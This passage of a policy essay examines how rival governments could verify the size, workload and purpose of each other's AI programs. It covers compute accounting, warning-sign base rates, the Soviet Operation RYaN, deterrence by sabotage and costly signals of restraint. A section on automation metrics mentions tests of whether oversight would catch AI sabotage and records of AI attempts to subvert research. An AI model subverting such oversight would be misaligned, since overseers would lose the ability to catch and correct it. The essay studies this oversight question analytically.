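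Anyone who knew the quantities involved could therefore see through the Soviet cover story. Quantity would be a less useful test for AI, because nobody knows how much compute genuine safety research needs, and it may need a lot.

The case also shows how a state that uses defense as cover comes to expect the same of others. Alibek recalled believing that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons program that President Nixon had ended in 1969. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of one. But real defensive work can also look alarming. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this legal, while some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. The history of biological research clearly proves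 that defense can serve as cover, but it does not show how often defensive programs are false.

### Publishing budgets and sharing results

A state might try to remove these doubts by publishing how much it spends on safety, but the figure would depend on who decides what counts. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on research, including $50 million on dangerous-capability tests and interpretability and $200 million on alignment training. It could truthfully report that safety accounts for 5 percent of its research spending or, if it counts alignment training, 25 percent. A laboratory that announces a pause for safety reasons has similar freedom to decide which work continues.

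Laboratories and researchers usually decide for themselves which of their work to call safety research. Ren and colleagues describe work getting this label because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, because a company wants to look responsible, or because a grant applicant wants money. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers on each team and comparing how much AI speeds up safety and capability work. Those figures would be useful, but they would still depend on how the company labels its teams. An independent auditor could apply one definition to everyone if both governments accepted the auditor.

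Ren and colleagues propose a more objective rule, which is to report how closely each safety benchmark tracks general capability. This would expose a laboratory that counted ordinary progress as safety. It would not address the worry about control, because a method could make a model more obedient without making it more capable, and a bid for dominance requires obedient models.

Sharing results would be more convincing than publishing a budget, because a rival could test them. Sharing worked in the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

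Alignment training is harder to separate from the model it controls. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research could raise capability everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden flaw. Chen and colleagues, for example, published the code for their experiment, so a foreign laboratory can study the faults they fixed, but it can also adapt their automated research system to other goals. The laboratory would still need a capable model to run the agents, which limits how much it gains from the code.

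Researchers already share a good deal of safety work. Since 2017, China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues favor cooperation between rivals on shared protocols and verification methods. Verification can help both states check commitments without making either one's models more powerful. Methods for controlling the most capable systems are much harder to share, because they may make a rival's bid for dominance possible.

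## What compute accounting can and cannot show

Compute is the part of an AI program that outsiders can measure best, because chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and need a large power supply. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a set of chips has performed and checking that total against the uses their operator declares. A rival government could use it to learn how large a program is. To decide how worried to be, that government would also want to know what kind of work the chips did, which is harder to establish, and what the work was for, which is harder still.

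### What outsiders can count

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data center.

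Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch had located the buildings that house only about 3 million of the chips, or 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence service would presumably find more.

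Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their cooling equipment makes them recognizable. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

Power meters and the chips' own records provide more detail, but usually only with the operator's cooperation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100 chips already have counters for operations, data movement and power. Since the operator controls the chips, a rival would also need proof that nobody had altered the readings.

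### From chips to operations

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company could apply to each of its customers:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. The company can work out the other figures from the chips' specifications, its billing records and its logs of which customer had which chips.

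Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^5 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Outsiders seldom know the utilization. At 30 percent, these chips would have performed 2.3 × 10^26 operations in that time; at 50 percent, 3.9 × 10^26; and at 100 percent, the maximum, 7.8 × 10^26. An observer can calculate this maximum knowing only the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The observer has to specify a number format, because many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

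Electricity use provides another estimate of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying the energy that chips use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number varies with the work, so a single energy reading yields a "menu of options", with one total if the chips were training a model and another if they were running one. The operator would then have to produce results that match one of the options.

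A power meter is a weak check on an operator who wants to hide something. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work as large as everything the machine could have done in its declared format. Extra checks, such as re-running some of the declared work, cut the possible hidden work to about 6 percent of capacity. For the 100,000 chips above, that is still almost 5 × 10^25 operations.

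### One total and several possible programs

A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations on a single training run would have had to report the model. If the developer had instead divided the same total among 3,000 experiments, each would have used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the reporting threshold.

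The chips may have been running an existing model rather than training one. A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each internal number it uses to process that token. A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 3 × 10^26 operations would process about 1.5 × 10^15 tokens.

Those tokens might have gone to customers, in which case they would cover about 17 billion answers a day at 1,000 tokens each. They might instead have gone to automated researchers. If an expert-level AI researcher needed 500,000 tokens for a day's work, the cluster could run about 35 million of them. No company has AI researchers that good yet, and the true number of researchers could be several times higher or lower. A rival that knew the exact token total still could not tell whether the cluster was serving a popular chatbot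 or accelerating AI research.

### Quantity, workload and purpose

The quantity of computation is the total number of operations. The workload is the kind of computation, such as training a model, running one or simulating the weather. The purpose is what the developer, or the state behind it, wants the results for. Most verification proposals are designed to check quantity and workload.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed scheme. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the recorded training would have produced weights that match the saved fingerprints. Inspectors would also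 track chips from the factory, which would make it hard for a developer to train on chips unknown to them.

Shavit estimated that if the world had ten million chips, about 230 inspectors could have a 90 percent chance of detecting any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch counts twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so about twice as many inspectors would be needed if nothing else changed.

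Such inspections could establish how much compute a training run used, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, and how well the model did on agreed tests. Shavit saw "no easily-observable difference" from outside between training a model to benefit society and training one for criminal misuse, because both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspectors who could check the code and data would learn more about the purpose, but only if the code or data reflected it. The scheme also misses small training runs and whatever people do with copies of a finished model.

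Baker and colleagues cover both training and running models. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters went undeclared. Six largely independent layers of evidence could support these checks: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors for power and similar quantities, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

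Suppose the operator of the 100,000 chips declares one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization, the run needs about 139 million chip-hours. The cluster had 216 million available, so if all the chips were busy, the operator has to explain the other 77 million. If the inspectors believe that a competent developer would reach 50 percent, they will attribute only 111 million chip-hours to the run and treat 105 million as unexplained, so they could suspect an honest developer with inefficient software of cheating.

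The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress, and note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Programs that rely on staff could start sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

These programs also come closest to revealing purpose, because an employee may know what a project is for, but Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to narrow, agreed questions to protect secrets. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who have anything to reveal. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff. Far fewer people may know about a later model if AI systems do most of the work on it, so automated AI research would weaken the layer of verification that could reveal the most about the model's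 purpose.

The other way Baker and colleagues' report addresses a program's purpose is through a hypothetical rule against frontier models specialized for military work, which a treaty might express as a limit on training with weapons data. They concede that narrow military uses may often need only small-scale AI, which their methods are not designed to detect.

Newer work has focused on recognizing workloads from physical measurements. Kimpson and colleagues note that these measurements can reveal the type of workload, but that existing methods lose accuracy when the operator disguises it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that even when operators are honest, power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

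For whole data centers, the evidence comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers operators who train a model while declaring that they are only running models. When the operator did nothing else to hide the training, the paper's detection method caught at least 96 percent of cases, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 monitored workloads were hidden training, the method would raise about 19 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so inspectors would still need a way to follow up.

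Two other methods would help inspectors test a declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the declared workload with the electric current a chip draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address which workloads a treaty should allow.

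| Source | Method | Quantity | Workload | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Counting chips and sites | A ceiling | No | No |
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* | Cloud records | Yes, for each customer | No | No, though the customer's identity is a clue |
| Shavit | Chip logs and training records | Yes, for large training runs | Yes, for large training runs | Only if it shows in the code or data |
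| Baker and colleagues | Six layers of evidence | Yes, if the technology matures | Yes, if the technology matures | Partly, through staff or rules on data |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power as a limit on hidden work | Loosely | No | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power as a sign of training | No | Training or not | No |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Electric current | No | Tests the declared type | No |
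| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Logs of data traffic | Evidence for later checks | Evidence for later checks | No |

Baker and colleagues consider broad classes of workload, such as training a model or running one, too coarse to complete any of their four checks. These classes are especially unhelpful to a rival worried about automated AI research, because a chatbot that answers customers and a team of automated researchers both count as running a model.

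### Why purpose escapes the count

Even a complete record of a general model's training may contain little beyond ordinary text, code and practice problems, because the model has many possible users. A coding assistant and a tool for attacking networks would both need this material.

Efficiency gains also increase what a developer can do with a given amount of compute. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, 3 × 10^26 operations will achieve next year what would take 9 × 10^26 today. A rival reassured by that total this year may have no reason to be reassured by it next year, yet a count of operations would not show the difference. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data may be as important to watch as chips, citing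 the surprise that DeepSeek's R1 model caused in Washington.

Some gains in AI capability do not show up in training compute at all. Daley points out that reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, can acquire new capabilities without a new training run. Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving a model after its main training ends. A treaty that counted only large training runs could therefore miss a program whose models were improving quickly.

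Financial records could help distinguish customers' token use from that of automated researchers, and Baker and colleagues include audits among their supplementary checks. At $5 per million tokens, 1.6 × 10^15 tokens would bring in about $8 billion. A developer with only $2 billion in sales over those 90 days must have used most of the tokens itself, given them away or charged much less. For a fuller picture, governments would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information, because much of it exists only inside the companies. The reports would show how much AI research was going on, but not which bank, ministry or army would use the results.

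Jervis observed that when defensive and offensive weapons look alike, governments judge each other mainly by how many weapons they have. Compute accounting would measure the amount of compute more accurately but would not make that amount easier to interpret. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and set sabotage plans in motion, but China is preparing a national cloud computing service. The officials' chip count is correct, so better counting would not prevent the mistake.

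### What a total can rule out

Advanced AI chips are easier to account for than any other input to an AI program. Baker and colleagues compare inputs by how specialized they are and how much physical space they take up. Chips are fairly specialized, and they are bulky in the numbers that a frontier program needs. Electricity and water have many other uses, data and algorithms fit on a few storage devices, and skilled researchers can do many kinds of work. Daley adds that a large training run can produce evidence before the model is finished, while a rival still has time to respond. That may be enough for an agreement that only requires states to declare such runs.

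An upper limit on a country's compute can also cast doubt on a rumor. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributed to China could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. If an American analyst heard that a secret Chinese program had used 10^28 operations in a single quarter, the program would have needed nearly three times that many chips. The rumor could still be true if China owned chips that Epoch had missed or credited to someone else, and the analyst would know to look for them.

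Compute also limits automated research. A country with 5,000 chips instead of 100,000 could run about 1.7 million of the hypothetical researchers instead of 35 million, whatever it wanted them for. If its methods became three times as efficient every year, it would need about 2.7 years to match what the larger cluster can do now. If the leading country's methods improved at the same rate, the gap would remain twentyfold. Compute is therefore a better guide to a state's relative position than to what it can build.

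Compute accounting will become less reliable as dangerous capabilities require fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose the ability to monitor known sites and track new chips, because smaller sites are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, to give governments time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

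## Warning signs of a bid for dominance

A government that cannot tell the purpose of a rival's AI research from its size may watch for events that would usually come before a hostile move, a practice intelligence services call indications and warning. In AI, one sign of a bid for dominance might be a laboratory that suddenly stops selling its best models. But many of these signs also accompany ordinary progress, so a government could apply its list of signs correctly and still be wrong most of the time.

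### Lists, baselines and thresholds

To use indications and warning, analysts need a list of signs, a baseline for how common each sign is in normal times, and a threshold at which they raise the alarm. Suppose an American analyst tracks how much of a Chinese laboratory's compute goes to internal research instead of customers. For two years the share has stayed between 30 and 40 percent, except for brief rises to 50 percent before each new model. If the analyst sets the threshold at 45 percent, he will raise an alarm before every new model. Setting it at 70 percent would avoid these false alarms, but a laboratory that shifts its compute gradually could be well into a bid for dominance before he notices.

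The baseline also goes out of date. If automation leads every laboratory to use 70 percent of its compute internally, a threshold based on older usage will flag them all.

A list for AI might include these signs:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a rival could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute moves from customers to internal research | AI has become more useful in research, or the company is preparing its next model. | Higher prices, tighter usage limits, slower service, leaks from staff |
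| A company withholds its best models from sale | The models are unsafe, expensive to run or easy to copy. | Company statements, gaps in the usual release schedule |
| Researchers stop publishing | Competitors would copy their work. | Counts of papers and conference talks |
| The state takes control of laboratories | The government fears theft or accidents. | New laws, appointments, budgets and security clearances |
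| Owners harden sites against attack | They fear sabotage. | Satellite images of excavation, air defenses and separate power supplies |
| Armed forces integrate the models | Armies adopt most useful technologies. | Contracts, exercises, recruitment |

Hardened sites are among the easiest signs to observe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a rival would have years to notice the work. A shift of compute toward internal research is a more direct sign of accelerating AI research, but it is harder to see because counting chips does not reveal it.

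The same sign can also mean different things in different countries. If the US government took control of a private laboratory, it would be departing sharply from its usual practice. AI Frontiers points out that China's leading AI companies already have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. State influence over a Chinese laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of a change in plans.

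### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 2 percent of the surges that an intelligence service observes in rivals' AI research are dominance bids. One sign appears in 80 percent of the bids, but also in 10 percent of ordinary surges. Out of 1,000 surges, the service would see:

| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance bids** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Ordinary surges** | 98 | 882 | 980 |
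| **Total** | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 percent, are right. The sign appears in most bids, but ordinary surges are so much more common that a small share of them produces most of the alarms. For half its alarms to be right, the service would need a sign that appeared in only about 1.6 percent of ordinary surges.

The warning sign is still useful, because its presence raises the probability of a bid for dominance from 2 percent to 14 percent, and its absence lowers it to about 0.5 percent. A 14 percent chance may justify a closer look or a direct question to the other government, but not an attack on a nuclear power's data centers.

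Nobody knows the true share of surges that are dominance bids, because there is no record of past bids in AI to count. If it were 10 percent, the same alarm would be right 47 percent of the time, and if it were 0.5 percent, about 4 percent of the time. An analyst's interpretation of an alarm therefore depends heavily on the share they assumed beforehand.

### Why a longer list may not help

An analyst might reduce false alarms by waiting for a second sign. If the second sign has the same rates as the first and is independent of it, both will appear in about 13 of the 20 bids and 10 of the 980 ordinary surges, so an alarm based on both would be right about 57 percent of the time. Requiring a third such sign would raise that to about 91 percent.

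The signs of a dominance bid are unlikely to be independent, because ordinary progress can produce them together even when nobody is planning to dominate anyone. When AI becomes better at research, a laboratory has reason to give its AI systems more compute. It may keep its best model for its own use and publish less so that competitors cannot catch up. The model is then a more attractive target for thieves, so the government helps guard it, and the armed forces want to use it.

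Suppose that once the first sign has appeared, a second follows in 90 percent of bids and 80 percent of ordinary surges. Both signs then appear in about 14 bids and 78 ordinary surges, so an alarm based on both is right 16 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the first sign alone. If each further sign follows the others at the same rates, an alarm based on all six is right only 23 percent of the time. An analyst who treated the six signs as independent would be more than 99.9 percent sure that a bid was under way.

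A better list would consist of signs that ordinary AI progress does not produce, such as an order to prepare demands on a defeated rival. But governments usually get such evidence from a spy or an intercepted message, and a government that already has it needs the list much less.

### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 the leaders of the Soviet Union and its intelligence service, the KGB, told KGB officers at a closed meeting that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB then began Operation RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") to detect the preparations. The effort became more urgent in February 1983, when headquarters ordered its foreign stations to keep a continual watch (Fischer, 1997, *A Cold War Conundrum*). The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB calculated that they could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes.

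The instructions told officers to watch the places where Western leaders made nuclear decisions, check blood bank supplies, and observe the heads of churches and banks. By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 signs, which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentary. The signs covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy, and included activity in the White House parking lot. In 1986 the East German foreign intelligence service reported that it could monitor 226 of them to some degree.

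Officers looked for departures from peacetime behavior. But the KGB and its East German partners do not appear to have ranked or weighted the signs, and the files do not show how many they would have taken to mean an attack. With so many signs, some were likely to appear by chance. If each sign independently had a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about three would appear each month, and only about 5 percent of months would have none.

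Some of the signs, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Other signs could count against the West even when the measures behind them were defensive. Soviet and East German agents inside NATO learned that its crisis procedures were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack, but their superiors concluded that the same procedures could also help NATO prepare its own attack.

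Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Gordievsky called the result a "vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the work was a waste of time but followed orders and set up a round-the-clock center to monitor the signs.

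In November 1983, officers in NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise practiced the release of nuclear weapons. Several of the signs in the later catalogue appeared during the exercise or the larger maneuvers around it, including large airlifts of troops, protective clothing and new forms of communication. They appeared together because the participants were rehearsing for war, so seeing many of them was hardly stronger evidence of an attack than seeing one.

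According to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, which they had not, and suggested that the countdown to an attack might have begun. Fischer inferred from the KGB's emphasis on early warning that the Soviets probably meant to destroy the Pershings before the Americans could launch them, in which case a false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

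Historians disagree about how close it came to that. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was still "a fledgling research and development project" during the exercise and that Soviet leaders never thought it masked an attack. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told his East German counterpart that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, takes the fear more seriously. It cites Soviet records that support Gordievsky's account of RYaN and show that concern about war in the fall of 1983 reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Fischer, who had judged in 1997 that the war scare was real, later wrote that the stark tone of the KGB's messages had mesmerized him and other commentators.

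The evidence that RYaN encouraged alarming reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly caused a war. Some of the people who ran it saw the danger. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer told Wolf that the signs needed to be more precise and that the services must avoid being deceived by them. The KGB nevertheless kept compiling the reports as the Cold War ended. A September 1987 report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack noted that NATO was eliminating its intermediate-range missiles.

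American analysts also had trouble interpreting the Soviet alarm. In a May 1984 intelligence estimate, they dismissed it as propaganda, partly because Soviet forces were not preparing for war on a large scale. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, the president's intelligence advisers concluded in a 1990 review that the United States had underestimated Soviet fear. An American list of warning signs for AI should therefore include signs that China is afraid, such as emergency protection for data centers after an American breakthrough.

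### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

Intelligence services can also miss important developments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed less computing infrastructure. AI Frontiers quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence had done some initial research on DeepSeek but had not warned of what the company had achieved.

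That is indirect evidence, since officials can overlook a warning or find it convenient to deny receiving one. R1 was also a product that anyone could download, so its release was no sign of a dominance bid. But the surprise exposes a gap in the list of signs. DeepSeek had not withheld its model or stopped publishing, and its chip count would have given observers less reason to worry than those of its American competitors. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms, which need not leave a trace visible to satellites.

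An intelligence service that misses one breakthrough may lower its threshold for raising an alarm to avoid missing the next. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 surges are bids for dominance. With the lower threshold, the service catches 95 percent of the bids instead of 80 percent, but it also raises an alarm for 30 percent of ordinary surges instead of 10 percent. It then catches 19 of the 20 bids and raises 294 false alarms, so only 6 percent of its alarms are right.

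### What deterrence by sabotage requires observers to see

False alarms matter more when a government plans to act on them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state would deter its rivals from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. A government can wait until a nuclear attack has happened before retaliating, but it would have to recognize a bid for dominance while the work was still going on.

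To interfere in time, observers would need to distinguish a project that threatens other states from a data center that only serves consumers. They would also need to recognize what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that is fully autonomous rather than assisted by AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn a great deal, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would let them watch most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models, though they describe this idea as speculative.

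Jason Ross Arnold argues in a 2025 AI Frontiers critique that rivals cannot observe each other well enough for this to work. Chips and data centers are poor guides to how far a project has advanced, as R1 suggests. A breakthrough might come faster than spies or inspectors could report it. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, so a rival has many places to watch. Spying to check on a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could itself raise tensions. Arnold fears that each government might attack early because it expected the other to.

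In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They argue that governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival in either case, and that clear warnings, talks and inspections would make that temptation less dangerous. They cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to act. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

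They are right that their proposal does not create the uncertainty. But a government that has promised to sabotage a dominance bid is under more pressure to act on a doubtful sign, because its threats will lose credibility if it waits. Their reply shows that inspections would help, but not that governments could tell a dominance bid from ordinary progress before inspections were in place.

The reply also makes hardening more important as a warning sign. If a rival keeps protecting its project despite demands for openness and repeated interference, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as ample proof of belligerent intent. But a state that only wants security also has reason to protect its data centers once others threaten to sabotage them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hardening appears in 80 percent of dominance bids and 10 percent of ordinary surges, so an alarm is right 14 percent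 of the time. If threats of sabotage lead half of the ordinary programs to harden their sites, the alarm is right only about 3 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against such fortifications. If states kept to them, a buried data center would again be a better warning sign.

An intelligence recursion would be harder to detect than a buried data center. At Anthropic in August 2026, people still supervised the research that Claude led. A company might move to full autonomy by no longer requiring a person to approve the work, without buying chips or altering a building.

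### Which measures of automation a foreign observer could obtain

Better data might help observers recognize that change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast it is advancing and how well people oversee it. The paper is written for companies, governments and independent researchers, and does not cover what a rival state could learn from them. The right-hand column below is a judgment based on who holds the data and how sensitive it is.

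| Metrics | What a foreign observer could obtain |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks; tests for misaligned behavior; gains in compute efficiency | A good deal, from published results and released models, but little about unreleased ones |
| Number and performance of researchers; division of compute between activities | Rough estimates of headcount and compute use from public sources |
| Compute as a share of research spending | An estimate, if the company publishes detailed accounts |
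| Experiments comparing people with AI; staff surveys on productivity | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; AI's role in major decisions; researchers' use of time; defects in AI-written work; attempts by AI to subvert research; lists of what AI may do without approval | Very little without spies or the company's consent |

The bottom row has the metrics that would best reveal an intelligence recursion. A list of AI systems' permissions would show whether they could start a large training run without approval. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether people still designed experiments or mostly reviewed the work of AI systems. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive even within a company's own country, because it would expose how the company makes decisions and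 sets its strategy.

The metrics that are easier to measure are more ambiguous. If a laboratory's research staff falls from 1,000 to 700 while its models keep improving, AI may have replaced those 300 people, or competitors may have hired them. Gains in compute efficiency may come from better data rather than automated research.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the most useful figures in confidence, including how companies divide their compute, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Confidential reports to Washington would help officials there understand American laboratories, but Beijing would not see the reports. Industry totals would be safer to share, but they could hide a change at the laboratory that mattered most. If five equally large laboratories each use 40 percent of their compute for internal research and one raises its share to 80 percent, the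 industry average rises only to 48 percent.

Separate figures for each laboratory would give foreign observers a better baseline, although none of the 14 metrics measures what a state intends to do with its AI. If all five laboratories raised their internal use from 40 to 60 percent in the same year, the most likely explanation would be a general advance in automation. If only one laboratory did so, just after its government had taken control of it, a rival state would have more reason to investigate.

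## Whether declared restraint can be believed

A government that cannot infer a rival's aims from the rival's research may still hear it promise restraint. The promise is informative only if a state with hostile aims would be less likely to make it. Cheap talk, a statement that is no harder to make when false than when true, does not meet this condition. Every state would claim to want only security, so the claim should not change an observer's estimate of its aims. A costly signal can change that estimate because it is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too burdensome to imitate.

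### When a pause is informative

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a message costly. A state can sink costs by spending resources up front that it cannot recover, as when it mobilizes troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that hurts it only if it breaks its word, usually because voters would punish a leader who backed down. A government could sink costs by scrapping a half-built data center, or tie its hands by publicly promising never to train a model above a certain size.

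Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that signals of restraint can reassure only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The gesture must therefore carry a risk that a security-seeking state would accept but that would deter a dominance-seeking state from copying it.

Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival believes its declared restraint and stops racing. By pausing AI research, a security-seeking state loses 6 in income and progress, while a dominance-seeking state loses 15 because it also loses time it needs to get far enough ahead. Overall, the security-seeker gains 4 by pausing and the dominance-seeker loses 5. Only the security-seeker would pause, so a rival that sees a state pause can believe that it seeks security.

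If the dominance-seeker can announce a pause, continue in secret and escape 60 percent of the cost, its cost falls to 6 and its net gain is 4, so it imitates the pause. Both types then announce a pause, and the observer learns nothing from the announcement. With these numbers, an announced pause stops being informative once a cheat can escape more than a third of the cost. Inspections could make it informative again. A cheat that inspectors catch still bears the cost of 6 but is not believed, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent.

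The example assumes that being believed is worth the same to both types. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the dominance-seeker has more to gain, because a trusting rival will not attack it before it is ready. If being believed is worth 20 to the dominance-seeker, it will accept even a real pause that costs 15 and wait for a better moment. Patell and Guest therefore think sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint in AI.

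Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a more hopeful view, that peaceful states can always find signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and noted that there was little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

### How reassurance can leave a state exposed

In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Evan Montgomery argued that a security-seeking state must often make itself more vulnerable to prove its motives. Suppose offensive and defensive AI research look alike, and a state needs 60 units of research to defend itself, but its rival feels threatened by anything above 40. Because the rival can judge only the total, the state has to cut to 40 to reassure it, which leaves the state 20 units short. If the rival could tell the two kinds of research apart, the state could close its offensive laboratories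 and keep all 60 units for defense.

Montgomery also found that states struggle to reveal their motives in the situation Jervis called doubly stable, where defense has the advantage and looks different from offense. Even aggressors have good reason to buy defenses there, so buying them proves little, and a state has to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives safely only when offense and defense look different and neither has the advantage. In automated AI research, offense and defense do not look different.

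Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that military restraint can also weaken a peaceful state against countries it was not trying to reassure. An American pause meant to reassure China, for example, would also slow work on defenses against Russian hackers. This risk makes honest states reluctant to send strong signals, and the weak ones they send instead are easier for dishonest states to imitate.

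### Four kinds of cost in AI

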